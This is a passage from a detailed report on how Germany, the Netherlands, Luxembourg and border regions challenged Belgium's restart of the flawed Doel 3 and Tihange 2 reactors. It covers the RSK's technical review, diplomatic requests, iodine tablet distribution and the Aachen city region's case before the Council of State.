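### Ilse Tweer's critique

In December 2015, within weeks of the approval, Greens/EFA co-president Rebecca Harms commissioned Ilse Tweer to assess the documents that FANC had published. The group published Tweer's comments on 14 January 2016, and INRAG (2018) later recommended them as a summary of the problems with the new safety case.

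Tweer concentrated on the irradiation tests and how the experts had interpreted them. The main objection in the Greens/EFA summary is that the VB395 forging had a different manufacturing history. Electrabel had treated it as representative because its flaws looked similar, and FANC had accepted this.

ORNL had already conceded part of the point, since it considered VB395 and the German forging KS02 relevant mainly because they contained flakes. Like FANC, it still regarded the extra embrittlement derived from VB395 as added caution. But if VB395 is not representative of the vessels, the added amount is arbitrary, and the true amount could be higher or lower.

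The fracture calculation is the best reply to this. The prediction matters for only 11 flaws, and for those it would have to be wrong by at least 80°C to change the result. The unexpected result in VB395, which had kept both reactors shut for more than a year and a half, exceeded the prediction by about 50°C.

That reply still depends on the assumption that irradiated steel with flakes keeps the minimum toughness of ordinary vessel steel. The evidence that flakes do not reduce toughness came from VB395 and KS02, a German forging of a different composition. If VB395 is rejected, only KS02 remains. Tweer's objection therefore weakens the experimental support for the approval, but it does not show that any flaw in either vessel would spread.

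## Germany's request for a shutdown and the work of its experts

In December 2015, experts for the German government were studying FANC's documents, as was Ilse Tweer. The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) advises Germany's federal environment ministry (BMUB, shortened to BMU in 2018). Its 16 members come from inspection companies, research institutes, universities, reactor operators and manufacturers. They could question the Belgian experts, but they did not have FANC's full files and had no say in its decision.

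### Questions after each approval

BMUB contacted FANC as soon as it heard of the flaws in July 2012. At its request, specialists from GRS attended the first international meeting that August. In January 2013 the RSK reported on whether German reactors might have the same flaws. Its committee for pressure-retaining components and materials returned to the subject at the end of May, according to the RSK's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsnachweise für die Reaktordruckbehälter der belgischen Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 / Tihange-2* (2018). By then FANC had approved the first restart.

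BMUB sent FANC its written questions on 17 July 2013, when both reactors were running again. FANC answered most of them orally in August, but some answers relied on evidence the Germans could not see. For example, Electrabel's studies had convinced FANC and Bel V that emergency water could be treated as cooling the vessel evenly all the way round, but the Germans did not get the detailed results.

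As with the first restart, the committee reviewed the second after FANC had approved it. It met a month later, on 16 and 17 December 2015, and found FANC's reasoning coherent and plausible overall, but could not check parts of it, again because those parts relied on unpublished results. It drew up 15 questions, and German experts raised most of them at a meeting in Brussels on 11 and 12 January 2016.

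The Germans asked how Electrabel had verified its new formula for embrittlement, and learned that a final check would require steel from the vessels themselves. In answer to another question, they learned that Electrabel had not done a fracture analysis of how much load a cracked wall can carry once the steel begins to yield.

Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, the first of which is sound design and manufacture. The Germans asked whether other evidence could make up for a vessel that lacked the required quality. The Belgian side answered that a reactor could operate if its operator proved sufficient margins. BMUB wrote that this contradicted its basic understanding of how to assess a nuclear plant. This disagreement was about principle, so no further test could settle it, and the RSK's later work did not address it.

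Environment minister Barbara Hendricks met the Belgian interior minister, Jan Jambon, in Brussels on 1 February 2016. Jambon promised written answers as quickly as possible, BMUB reported that month. According to *Germany reassured "for now" over Belgian nuclear plants* (2016), Hendricks said she was reassured for the moment. The answers arrived on 19 February. The RSK committee considered most of them plausible but concluded on 17 March that it could not confirm the safety case was sound.

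### The four open points

A new German-Belgian working group met on 5 and 6 April 2016. BMUB reported that experts from both countries largely agreed on the uncertainties and on how little the methods had been tested, but disagreed on how much this weakened the safety case. FANC announced further experiments. *Offene Fragen zum Integritätsnachweis der Reaktordruckbehälter der Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 und Tihange-2*, a German paper written after the meeting, lists four subjects that were still open.

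The main concern was the calculation for *crack fields*, areas where many flakes lie close together. The German experts wanted experiments to prove that the single large crack in Electrabel's screening is at least as dangerous as the group of flakes it replaces, especially when heat and pressure load the steel in several directions at once. The calculation also treated the steel as equally strong in every direction, though it may not be in the streaks where the flakes lie. Inspectors might also have missed flakes hidden behind others, or small links between flakes that could help a crack spread. BMUB noted that links of up to 4 millimetres could escape detection.

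The second subject was the load on the steel during an accident. Electrabel assumed that cold emergency water cools the inner wall evenly, but the water may run down it in streaks, with hot steel on either side. The paper cites experiments and calculations in which uneven cooling pulled the steel in a different direction and could put more load on some cracks near the surface.

The Germans also asked about residual stresses, which remain in the steel after manufacture. Welding the stainless steel lining onto a vessel leaves the steel just beneath it under tension, even after heat treatment. The materials testing institute at the University of Stuttgart (MPA) had measured tension of up to 200 megapascals in original vessel parts. Electrabel had not examined how this tension would affect a crack field when cold water enters the vessel.

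The remaining doubt concerned the code check on the wall's overall strength. The method applies to a wall without cracks, but Electrabel had extended it to a cracked one. The Germans thought this overestimated how far such a wall can stretch before it fails. Doel 3 had passed the check by only 1.6%, so even a small error could matter.

### The RSK's finding of April 2016

The RSK adopted a provisional assessment on 13 April. It saw no reason to assume that the vessel walls would fail in normal operation, but it could not verify that the vessels had the required safety margins for accidents.

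It found "no concrete evidence that the safety margins were exhausted", in the English wording of BMU's *Exchange with Belgium helps resolve outstanding issues on Doel und Tihange* (2018). But it could not confirm that the vessels reliably kept those margins. It asked for more experiments and calculations, and recommended neither stopping the reactors nor letting them run.

Some news reports overstated the RSK's doubt, which was limited to accidents. NucNet's *German Minister Urges Belgium To Shut Down Reactors For ‘Further Investigation’* (2016), for example, reported that the RSK could not confirm that the two reactors were safe.

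### Hendricks asks and Belgium refuses

On 20 April Hendricks asked the Belgian government to take both reactors off the grid until the open questions were resolved. In BMUB's *Nuclear safety experts advocate further tests on Tihange 2 and Doel 3* (2016), she argued that the RSK could not confirm the safety margins. She said a temporary shutdown would be a clear precaution and would show that Belgium took its neighbours' concerns seriously.

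The Japan Times (2016) quoted her deputy, Jochen Flasbarth, as saying that Germany had never made such a request to a neighbouring state. But AFP's *Germany asks Belgium to shut two old nuclear plants* (2016) reported that Germany had demanded in March that the French plant at Fessenheim be closed.

Belgium refused the same day. FANC said that the reactors met "the strictest possible safety requirements" and that it would work with its German counterparts only as long as both sides wanted to cooperate constructively, according to The Local's *Germany spars with Belgium over ageing nuclear plants* (2016). FANC's director-general, Jan Bens, said that the Germans had asked many questions but that FANC had already considered every issue they raised, NS Energy reported. Finance minister Johan Van Overtveldt told parliament that there was no reason to take the reactors offline, according to the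 broadcaster BRF.

Experts on both sides wanted more tests, so the dispute was about whether the reactors should run in the meantime. Hendricks wanted them shut down until the safety margin was confirmed. FANC considered that it had already confirmed the margin, and it did not reopen its decision over the doubts of a foreign body that had only part of the evidence.

FANC's position had weaknesses. The agency had required Electrabel to demonstrate the vessels' strength "with certainty", but experienced specialists still could not follow parts of the demonstration. Bens's remark is also hard to reconcile with the January meeting, where the Germans learned that nobody had done the fracture analysis for a yielding wall. In 2013, FANC had also let the reactors run while tests were under way, and one of those tests then went badly.

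Hendricks did not specify which results would be enough for a restart, and nobody knew how long the experiments would take. Doel 3 had only about six years of permitted operation left, so a temporary stop could have used up much of that time. The RSK's doubts came partly from its limited access to Belgian documents, which a shutdown would not have changed.

### The agreement of December 2016

Hendricks and Jambon signed a nuclear safety agreement on 19 December 2016 after about ten months of negotiations, according to BMUB's *Germany and Belgium want to improve exchange of information on nuclear* (2016). Clean Energy Wire reported that the agreement set up a joint commission that would meet at least once a year, and provided for the two countries to visit each other's plants.

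The country where a reactor stood still decided whether it could run. Clean Energy Wire quotes Hendricks on Belgium's extension of reactor lifetimes: "this remains a national issue and there's nothing we can do about it". Its report includes Doel 3 and Tihange 2 in the extension, but their legal closing dates were still 2022 and 2023.

The commission first met for two days in 2017. BMUB's *First meeting of the German-Belgian Nuclear Commission* lists experts from the ministry, FANC and the German states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate. The German side used the meeting to remind Belgium of the shutdown request, according to Clean Energy Wire's *First meeting of German-Belgian nuclear commission*.

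### The answers of 2018

The technical questions took two years to work through. BMUB sent FANC a more precise list in June 2016, and FANC replied on 28 September. The RSK and its committee then discussed the reply for months, and BMUB sent the remaining questions on 28 August 2017, eleven months after FANC's reply. Meanwhile, German states and towns backed lawsuits against the restart, and the Aachen region gave out iodine tablets.

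Experts from both countries met in Brussels on 2 February 2018, and the RSK adopted its final opinion on 23 May.

| Open point | What the Belgian side presented | The RSK's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flakes | In the worst case, a second flake behind the first raises the load by just under 5% | Resolved |
| Uneven cooling | Both reactors match a standard Westinghouse design, for which earlier research supports the assumption of even cooling | Resolved |
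| Residual stresses | With 100 megapascals of extra tension, the two worst flakes remain acceptable by a wide margin | Resolved |
| Code check | New fracture calculations show that the wall withstands 1.5 times the design pressure | Resolved |
| Combined forces on a flake | The formula is well established and used in several engineering procedures | Not shown to be cautious in every case |
| Tests of the method for crack fields | Two bending tests on VB395 agree with the calculation | Too few, and not representative |

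The German questions had led to new calculations, which supported the Belgian position. The residual stress calculation used only half the highest value measured in Stuttgart, but applied it to the first 25 millimetres of steel. The Belgian experts said that such tension reaches only a few millimetres deep. On uneven cooling, the RSK cited research published in 1993, so both sides could probably have settled that point much earlier.

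The RSK also found it plausible that the flakes dated from manufacture and considered the inspections reliable enough for the safety analysis. It called the embrittlement formula a pragmatic approach.

### What remained to test

The RSK had objected that Electrabel's original comparison for the bending tests used a very low value for the steel's toughness. This lowers the predicted breaking load, so the real bar holds more than predicted even if the method is poor.

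In 2018 the Belgian experts replied that the calculation matched the measured loads only if they assumed a toughness above the median, and argued that the method was therefore cautious. The RSK disagreed because the toughness of brittle steel varies widely, so two results could show only that calculation and experiment agreed within the normal scatter. Also, only one crack had carried a high load in the tests, and it was tilted by about 32 degrees, while the steepest flake found in VB395 was tilted by 15.

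Like Bel V, the RSK had doubts about the formula for the combined forces on a tilted flake. The formula treats steel as equally resistant to opening and sliding, while a German guideline gives a cautious value for its resistance to sliding, 87% of its resistance to opening. Even for a crack under pure sliding, this difference would raise the effective load by only about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87).

A more serious problem was that the formula was designed for single cracks. In a crack field, neighbouring cracks change the load, and the RSK wrote that the assessment of these vessels therefore went beyond scientifically validated methods. In its closing summary, the RSK was milder and mentioned only a remaining question about "sufficient" experimental support.

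This gap matters because the 2015 approval relied on low calculated loads, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had not tested the grouping. The RSK examined the treatment of groups and found that the experiments did not yet support it well enough, but it did not find that any load was too high.

Two research programmes were meant to fill the gap. Several German university institutes, including the MPA in Stuttgart, were studying crack fields with experiments and computer models, and FANC confirmed that Belgian institutions would contribute. Bel V was working with two French institutes, IRSN and the atomic energy commission CEA. They planned to bend cross-shaped samples of VB395, which loads the steel in more than one direction.

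Both programmes had begun before the RSK adopted its opinion, which gives no date for their results. The German government left it to FANC to decide whether the results should affect its assessment, and did not ask Belgium to stop the reactors pending the results. In 2021, a year before Doel 3 closed, researchers in Stuttgart were still presenting work on how to measure fields of flakes with ultrasound.

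### How the ministry and the press presented the opinion

BMU announced the opinion on 9 July 2018 and acknowledged that one aspect needed further study. The RSK had written that the question about experimental validation remained, but BMU wrote that it "was also answered" and that more experiments could make the results more robust.

The new environment minister, Svenja Schulze, defended the 2016 request as right at the time and said the RSK's assessment "does not change my overall critical attitude" towards old nuclear plants in neighbouring countries. She argued that nuclear power always carried a residual risk and that longer lifetimes were the wrong approach, so Germany's opposition no longer depended on the flakes. She took Belgium at its word that both reactors would close on schedule.

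The newspaper *Aachener Nachrichten* ran a headline saying that Belgium's reactors were safe. Members of the Left party quoted this and other press statements in questions to the government, which are reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Stellungnahmen der Reaktorsicherheitskommission und des Bundesministeriums für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2018). The members quoted Rudolf Wieland, chairman of the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), as saying nine days after the headline that neither he nor the commission had stated whether it was safe to keep the reactors running.

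### The critics of the opinion

The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt and eleven other organisations responded with an open letter, *Belgische Rissereaktoren bleiben brandgefährlich*. They objected that the RSK had only checked whether documents from FANC were plausible, and that this does not prove a reactor is safe. They argued that the vessel is so important that any open question should lead to a negative verdict.

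The government largely accepted the first point. Kotting-Uhl, Krischer and colleagues (2018) had asked it 30 questions on behalf of the Greens in *Sicherheitsbewertung der belgischen Atomkraftwerke Tihange 2 und Doel 3 durch die Reaktorsicherheits-Kommission*. In its reply of the same title, the government wrote that only FANC had all the documents needed to judge the plants' safety (Bundesregierung, 2018). The RSK had assessed only whether the Belgian case for the vessels was sound. The government also confirmed that the documents did not show the flawed vessels to be as safe as vessels without cracks.

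Gerrit Niehaus, the head of nuclear supervision in Baden-Württemberg, expected a high-ranking expert body to do more than work through the studies it received. The BMU replied that the RSK's statutes did not allow the wider review he wanted.

The open letter also argued that the flakes must have formed during operation, citing calculations by René Boonen of the University of Leuven that the steel had not contained enough hydrogen during manufacture to form so many. But Electrabel estimated that the steel took up far less hydrogen in service than Krupp had allowed in the molten steel. If there was too little hydrogen during manufacture, operation is an even less likely source.

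The International Nuclear Risk Assessment Group (INRAG), a network of critical experts, met in Aachen on 13 and 14 April 2018, a few weeks before the RSK adopted its opinion. There, Mohr and Pistner of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, argued in *Technische Grundlagen zur Beurteilung der Rissbefunde in den Kernkraftwerken Tihange 2* that the safety case had too many uncertainties for such an important component.

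They pointed out that ultrasonic inspection produces only images of echoes, which a few experts interpret. Those experts had qualified the method on the assumption that the flaws were hydrogen flakes, so it might not recognise flaws with another cause. The latest inspections, in November 2016 and April 2017, had found more than 300 additional indications in Doel 3 and more than 70 in Tihange 2. The RSK, whose sources include the Stuttgart institute's review of these inspections, reported that they showed no sign of new or growing cracks.

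Mohr and Pistner also doubted that VB395 was representative and, like the RSK, that one large crack could stand in for a complex crack field. They raised uneven cooling and residual stresses too, issues the RSK considered resolved after the Brussels meeting in February. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how much uncertainty was acceptable in a reactor vessel. The government said it knew of INRAG's statement but had no document setting out its own position on the criticism.

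### The Framatome employees

Framatome had helped to build the reactors, and two of its employees sat on the RSK's committee for components and materials. The open letter pointed out that Framatome still supplied fuel to Doel and Tihange and that its parent company, EDF, part-owned the two disputed reactors.

The German government replied that a working group without Framatome staff had drafted the opinion. The two employees attended the meeting on 26 April 2018 at which the committee discussed the draft, but nobody from Framatome was present when the RSK adopted it unanimously on 23 May. The government saw no sign of bias and argued that people often gain the necessary expertise by working in the industry.

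The result does not suggest that Framatome controlled the opinion, since the RSK left the most important technical question open. But the two employees could easily have stayed away in April. RSK members had withdrawn from discussions before, for example during the review of German reactors after the Fukushima accident.

### Fuel exports to Doel and Tihange

Framatome made the fuel in Lingen, in the German state of Lower Saxony. The government gave the Left party the following figures for all seven Belgian reactors, in tonnes of heavy metal, which is essentially the weight of the uranium.

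| Year | Lingen's output | Exports to Doel and Tihange | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 455.6 | 17.2 | 3.8% |
| 2011 | 301.2 | 17.0 | 5.6% |
| 2012 | 396.7 | 17.2 | 4.3% |
| 2013 | 250.6 | 18.3 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | 307.7 | 6.5 | 2.1% |
| 2015 | 232.5 | 17.2 | 7.4% |
| 2016 | 249.6 | 69.4 | 27.8% |
| 2017 | not yet available | 37.7 | – |

In 2016, the year Hendricks asked for the shutdown, fuel exports to the two plants were four times those of the year before. The open letter called for an immediate stop to these deliveries and to exports of enriched uranium from Gronau. It also claimed that the Lingen factory would probably face closure without its Belgian orders. That is plausible for 2016, but until then Belgium had never taken more than 7.4% of the factory's output. In September 2018 the government reported no new applications to export fuel from Lingen to either plant.

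## How the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the border regions responded

On 26 April 2016, Luxembourg's government joined Germany's request for a temporary shutdown, six days after Hendricks made it. The Dutch government declined to join, and kept to that position when its parliament voted against it. Dutch MPs and many border towns wanted more than a temporary shutdown, and some wanted other reactors closed as well as the two with flaws.

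| Date | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2016 | German federal government | Belgium should take Doel 3 and Tihange 2 offline until the open questions are resolved |
| 26 April 2016 | Luxembourg's government | The same temporary stop |
| 17 May 2016 | Dutch government | None |
| 7 June 2016 | Lower house of the Dutch parliament | The Dutch government should join the other two and ask Belgium to close Doel and Tihange |
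| Motion of 16 May 2017 | Lower house of the Dutch parliament | The Dutch government should urgently ask Belgium to close Tihange |
| From 2016 | Aachen city region and its partners | Permanent closure of Tihange 2 |

Some of the opposition predated the discovery of the flaws. On 5 July 2012, three weeks before FANC emailed the other European regulators, the Dutch MP Van Tongeren noted in a motion (*Motie van het lid Van Tongeren*, 2012) that the provincial council of Limburg and several municipalities there had already called for Tihange to close.

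### The Dutch government and its parliament

Melanie Schultz van Haegen, the Dutch infrastructure minister, gave the government's reasons on 17 May 2016 in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2016). She wrote that FANC had the authority and knowledge to judge the reactors, and that European rules left such decisions to national authorities. FANC had briefed Dutch experts in Brussels two days after announcing the restart, and the experts also attended the January workshop where the Germans asked their questions. Dutch officials had since checked with Germany and Luxembourg and found that neither had information the Netherlands lacked.

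A second *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (7 July 2016) attributed the disagreement with Germany mainly to different engineering standards. German experts used their own national codes and wanted more research on certain accidents, while FANC used the American code and regarded that research as "nice to know". Experts at the Dutch nuclear regulator, the Autoriteit Nucleaire Veiligheid en Stralingsbescherming (ANVS), saw no substantive reason to doubt FANC's conclusions.

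This account understates the German objection, which was mainly that too few experiments supported Electrabel's treatment of closely spaced flaws. Neither letter mentions a Dutch review comparable to the RSK's. The minister relied on FANC's work and on the experts FANC had chosen.

On 7 June 2016 the Dutch lower house voted 78 to 72 to urge the government to ask for the plants' closure, according to AFP's *Dutch MPs urge closure of Belgian nuclear plants* (2016). Fokke and Vos (2016) cited the frequent stoppages at both plants, nuclear waste and the decision to let ageing reactors run for another ten years in their motion, *Motie van de leden Fokke en Jan Vos*. In *Motie van het lid Smaling*, Smaling (2016) proposed joining the German and Luxembourg request and then offering to help Belgium switch to other sources of electricity.

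Schultz van Haegen replied that, as far as she knew, Germany and Luxembourg had asked only about the two reactors with flaws, while the motions covered more than those two. She had told the Belgian interior minister, Jan Jambon, about parliament's view and its reasons, but did not make the request herself. She saw no new safety information in those reasons.

The same thing happened a year later. *Motie van het lid Wassenberg c.s.* (Wassenberg, Beckerman and colleagues, 2017) called on the government to ask "urgently" for Tihange to close, partly because FANC's own director had severely criticised safety policy there in two letters in 2016. Parliament adopted the motion. On 13 June 2017 the minister sent Jambon a copy with a covering letter, *Informatie over motie Nederlands parlement* (2017), saying she had no indication that safety was at stake or that she should call for closure. Her officials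 were also asking Germany and Luxembourg whether they had made such a request, and on what grounds, which is odd because she had described both requests to parliament the year before.

Dutch MPs also wanted to question FANC directly. Schultz van Haegen (2017), in *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu*, reported that FANC had declined for reasons of constitutional law and sovereignty but would keep sharing information with ANVS. FANC's director had already answered questions that January in the Benelux parliament, an assembly of MPs from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

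### Luxembourg's position

Luxembourg's government decided to "align itself with the German Governments position" and ask for a temporary closure pending new safety investigations, according to a letter by the minister responsible for the country's Division de la Radioprotection. In the letter, which the Dutch government later filed with its parliament, the minister called the decision a "political statement".

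According to the minister, Luxembourg's radiation protection experts, who attended the January 2016 workshop, thought the Belgian studies had been done in a comprehensible way. They noticed that participants disagreed about the remaining safety margins because of uncertainty over embrittlement. So the government's request was based more on the German experts' doubts than on its own experts' findings.

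Luxembourg made its own enquiries. An adviser to its environment ministry said after a 2016 meeting with Jambon that the country "did not get answers to all of our questions", according to an AFP report reprinted by Gulan Media. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg concerned at safety of Tihange nuclear plant in Belgium* reports that environment minister Carole Dieschbourg appointed a lawyer to study what the country could do about Belgian and French reactor licences. A secretary of state also travelled with health officials and members of the country's anti-nuclear committee to discuss Tihange.

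### States, towns and protesters

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia announced that it would join a lawsuit by the Aachen city region against Tihange 2 in the week before Hendricks made the federal government's request, according to Reuters' *Germany asks Belgium to take two nuclear reactors offline* (2016). The city region is a district authority that includes Aachen and its neighbours. Its law firm, Heuking, says in *Legal action against the continued operation of the Tihange 2 nuclear reactor* that two German states and more than 100 municipalities in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg support the city region.

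Towns also sought influence in Brussels, where on 14 June 2016 80 mayors and district leaders met Martin Schulz, then president of the European Parliament, according to a chronology by Aachen's city administration. The Aachen city region organised the INRAG conference of April 2018, which gave critics of the safety case a public platform. Within Belgium, the city council of Liège, downstream of Tihange, demanded the immediate closure of both reactors, as The Brussels Times reported in *Motion in Liège favours immediate closure of Tihange 2 and Doel 3*.

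On 25 June 2017 protesters formed a human chain along the road from Tihange to Aachen, a distance of 90 kilometres according to DW, but the reactors kept running. A spokesperson for Aachen told the BBC that year that the city had held repeated talks with Belgium but "didn't get them to shut down the reactors", as quoted by Global News (2017).

### Joint inspections

Dutch and Belgian inspectors carried out their first joint inspection at Doel on 20 January 2016. ANVS (2016) described the Dutch inspectors as observers who compared working methods with their Belgian hosts. ANVS had no formal powers in Belgium, so it wrote no inspection report of its own.

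The inspection covered improvements that followed the European stress test, a review of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. It did not cover the flaws in Doel 3's vessel, and a visit could hardly have settled that dispute. The Dutch learned more about how FANC worked, which may partly explain their confidence in the agency but is not independent evidence that the vessel was sound.

In September 2017 ANVS and FANC signed an agreement that formalised and extended their cooperation. By then the minister had concluded from the information FANC shared that she had no reason to press for extra measures.

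### The Dutch Safety Board's investigation

Public concern about incidents at Doel and Tihange led the independent Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) to start an inquiry in June 2016. It examined how the Netherlands worked with Belgium and Germany on four plants near the borders: Doel, Tihange, Borssele in the Netherlands and Emsland in Germany. The board published its findings on 31 January 2018.

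The Dutch Safety Board studied licensing, inspection, crisis plans and public information, and judged them against the law and its own expectations. Belgian and German organisations took part voluntarily. FANC asked whether the board had a "(democratic) mandate" over Belgian plants, according to the published comments on the draft, *Reacties op conceptrapport ‘Samenwerken aan nucleaire veiligheid’*.

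The board assumed that the national and international systems for supervising the reactors worked properly, and did not investigate whether the reactors were safe. The emergency authority for the Twente region objected that no research supported this assumption, and the board answered that it was a starting point, not a conclusion. ANVS (2018) left out this distinction in its response to the report and wrote only that the board saw no reason to question the international system.

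The board was fairly positive about contacts between the regulators. Its German summary, *Zusammenarbeit auf dem Gebiet der nuklearen Sicherheit* (2018), describes a regular exchange of information and expertise. But the board found that the Dutch minister and ANVS had not managed to pass their own trust in FANC on to the public. The regulators talked mostly about technical matters and paid too little attention to people's worries. Dutch municipalities near Doel did not always hear about licensing procedures in time to comment.

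The board was more critical of preparations for an accident, writing in *Cooperation on nuclear safety* that the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany would probably not cooperate smoothly in a real emergency. Several crisis plans barely mentioned the neighbouring country, the three countries had held few joint exercises, and the Netherlands had no agreement with Belgium or Germany on making joint decisions. People on opposite sides of a border could therefore receive different instructions.

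The board made three recommendations:

1. The Dutch government should work with Belgium and Germany to align emergency measures, crisis plans, exercises and public messages.
2. It should agree with both countries on how to take joint decisions during an accident.
3. ANVS should address public concern, explain incidents in plain language, and arrange for people within 20 kilometres of a plant to hear about licensing procedures across the border.

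ANVS broadly accepted the findings. Five months later the board reviewed the official responses in *Opvolging aanbevelingen rapport ‘Samenwerken aan nucleaire veiligheid’* (2018) and called them disappointing. The government and ANVS had mostly expressed cautious intentions and shown no sense of urgency. One concrete step was an April 2018 exercise with Belgian authorities, based on an imaginary accident at Borssele.

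The main disagreement was about emergency zones, the areas around a plant where authorities prepare protective measures. Belgium and Germany used larger zones than the Netherlands. ANVS suggested that the trend towards larger zones was partly due to public opinion rather than risk analysis. The board thought it more important that neighbouring countries use the same zones around the same plant.

The board also pointed to a leak at Doel in April 2018. ANVS did not hear of it straight away, and the Dutch side did not know at first that the leak was in the nuclear part of the plant. In May 2016 Schultz van Haegen had assured parliament that notification was working as agreed, citing a fault at Doel 1 that the operator had reported to ANVS during the night.

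### Iodine tablets and emergency plans

Neighbouring authorities could prepare for an accident without Belgium's permission. Those in the Aachen region began with iodine tablets, which fill the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it cannot absorb the radioactive kind. The tablets do not protect against other radioactive substances.

Experts expected radioactive material to reach Aachen in as little as three hours after an accident, depending on the weather, according to *Aachen*, an article on the medical website DocCheck. The article also quotes the endocrinologist Helmut Schatz, who said that an iodine tablet is only half as effective if taken three hours after the cloud arrives, and has no effect after ten. According to Stadt Aachen's *Sachstandsbericht Katastrophenschutzplanung Tihange* (2017), the city still planned in February 2017 to hand out tablets at polling stations during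 an accident, with identity checks. Many people would probably have received them too late.

North Rhine-Westphalia agreed to a one-off advance distribution of iodine tablets from 1 September to 30 November 2017. It covered the city and city region of Aachen and the districts of Düren, Euskirchen and Heinsberg, all within 100 kilometres of Tihange. StädteRegion Aachen's *Vorverteilung Jodtabletten* (2017), the leaflet for residents, sets out the rules. People up to the age of 45 could apply, as could pregnant and breastfeeding women of any age. For older people, the tablets carry a greater risk of thyroid disease than radioactive iodine does. Applicants requested a voucher, usually online, and exchanged it at a pharmacy for free tablets in packs of six.

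BRF gives the region's population as about 1.5 million, while the BBC's *Germans in Aachen get free iodine amid Belgium nuclear fears* puts the number of people offered tablets at about 500,000. At the start, officials forecast that more than a third of residents would take up the offer, DW reported.

The Netherlands ran its own distribution that autumn, sending iodine tablets to people's homes. It covered people up to the age of 40, and parents of children under 18, who lived within 100 kilometres of a nuclear plant. Claassen, Dusseldorp and Hagens (2019), in *Evaluatie distributie jodiumtabletten*, surveyed more than 4,900 people inside and outside the area. Almost 80% of the target group said they had received the tablets, and a year later more than 70% remembered where they kept them.

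About 60% of respondents said they would wait for official instructions in an accident, but about 30% said they would leave the area at once, and half said they would give their child an iodine tablet without being told to. According to a newspaper report cited by the Safety Board, hundreds of households in Limburg never received tablets, and the regional emergency authority deliberately kept quiet about the distribution mistakes.

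Luxembourg's plan is to give every resident iodine tablets in advance, according to Infocrise's *Taking potassium iodide tablets*. The age limit was 45 in Germany and 40 in the Netherlands, so a 43-year-old in Aachen qualified for tablets, but one across the border in Limburg qualified only if they had children. The Safety Board had warned about this kind of mismatch.

Tablets were also easier to arrange than evacuation. According to a brochure for the Aachen region published by Gemeinde Merzenich, German federal guidelines did not require authorities to plan an evacuation in advance at that distance from a plant. In the Netherlands, 20 of the 25 regional emergency authorities had territory in a nuclear planning zone, but the Twente authority wrote that several had not included a nuclear accident in their plans.

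### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost to the objector | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Experts' time | Two days for the first Dutch briefing; more than two years for the last answers to Germany | Reassured the Dutch government and led to new calculations for Germany |
| Joining inspections | Inspectors' time | Depends on the host's consent | Closer contact between regulators, but no power over the reactor |
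| Preparing for an accident | Tablets, exercises and staff | About 15 months from the first regional planning meeting in Aachen to the first tablets | Less harm from an accident, but the same chance of one |
| Demanding closure | Little money, but possibly some goodwill | Belgium refused Germany's request the same day | Neither reactor stopped |

Asking for information was the most useful way to influence the safety case. It worked best for Germany, whose specialists could identify gaps and keep asking about them. The Netherlands had similar access to FANC at the workshops but asked for less information, and Luxembourg largely relied on the German assessment.

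The demands for closure made the neighbours' concern public, but they probably did not cause the cooperation that followed. When Hendricks made the request, Germany was already negotiating its nuclear safety agreement with Belgium, and Dutch inspectors had visited Doel three months earlier.

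## Challenging the restart in court and under international agreements

A Belgian court had to give reasons for rejecting a challenge, whereas the government could reject a political demand within hours. The environment ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf assumed that German plaintiffs would lose in a Belgian court, according to Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek's *Nuclear Power Plant Tihange 2 in Belgium* (2016). Helmut Etschenberg, the head of the Aachen city region, was dissatisfied with this view and had lawyers examine the options. The city region brought two cases in Brussels against the restart of Tihange 2. Neither challenged the restart of Doel 3, which is farther from Germany.

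### The application to the Council of State

On 5 February 2016 the Aachen city region asked the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, to annul FANC's permission to restart Tihange 2, along with the decisions and reports that followed from it. FANC had published its evaluation but not the letter that gave Electrabel permission, so the application listed the decision's date as unknown, presumably 17 November 2015.

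The defendants were the Belgian state and FANC. Electrabel joined the case on their side. Its 107-page brief, *Mémoire en intervention* (2016), filed in June, sets out the arguments of all the parties. Electrabel opposed Aachen, so it had no reason to present Aachen's case at its strongest.

An application for annulment does not by itself suspend the decision it attacks. Tihange 2 kept running while the case was pending.

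### Who could sue

A claimant before the Council of State must have a personal and direct interest in the outcome. Aachen argued that it had such an interest because it lay 60 kilometres from the reactor, an accident would damage its property and disrupt its work, and German law made it responsible for disaster protection. Aachen would have fewer precautions to take if the reactor stopped.

Electrabel replied that a city region cannot fall ill, so any danger to health concerned its residents and not the authority. It relied on two earlier rulings by the Council of State. In 2004 the Council dismissed a case brought by the French towns of Wattrelos and Roubaix, which opposed a shopping centre across the border in Mouscron. In 2008 it dismissed a case brought by a Brussels municipality that feared more aircraft accidents under new flight paths, because that concern did not differ from the general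 public interest.

The 2008 ruling shows that Belgian authorities faced this obstacle too. Electrabel asked for translations of the German laws that Aachen cited but did not argue that a foreign authority could never sue.

North Rhine-Westphalia joined the case on Aachen's side, and a second German state, Rhineland-Palatinate, applied to do so in August 2016. In its *Beitrittsantragschrift* (application to join), Rhineland-Palatinate adopted all of Aachen's arguments but described its own interest more concretely. It owned forests and pasture within 100 kilometres of Tihange and sold game from them. Using a German government handbook, it calculated that caesium in the air could reach 100 times the level at which food becomes unsaleable, even 250 kilometres away. It added that Germany had destroyed an estimated 1,200 tonnes of wild boar meat between 1995 and 2015 because of the Chernobyl accident.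 Because the state stood to lose income as a landowner, this argument was harder to dismiss as a general public concern.

### Aachen's four grounds

Aachen first argued that FANC had broken Belgium's language laws by basing its decision on reports written in English, which is not an official language in Belgium. The state answered that the decision was a letter to Electrabel, which FANC had written in French, and that FANC had translated the passage it relied on. Electrabel added that FANC could correct a language error retroactively without the reactor having to stop, so winning on this ground would probably have achieved little.

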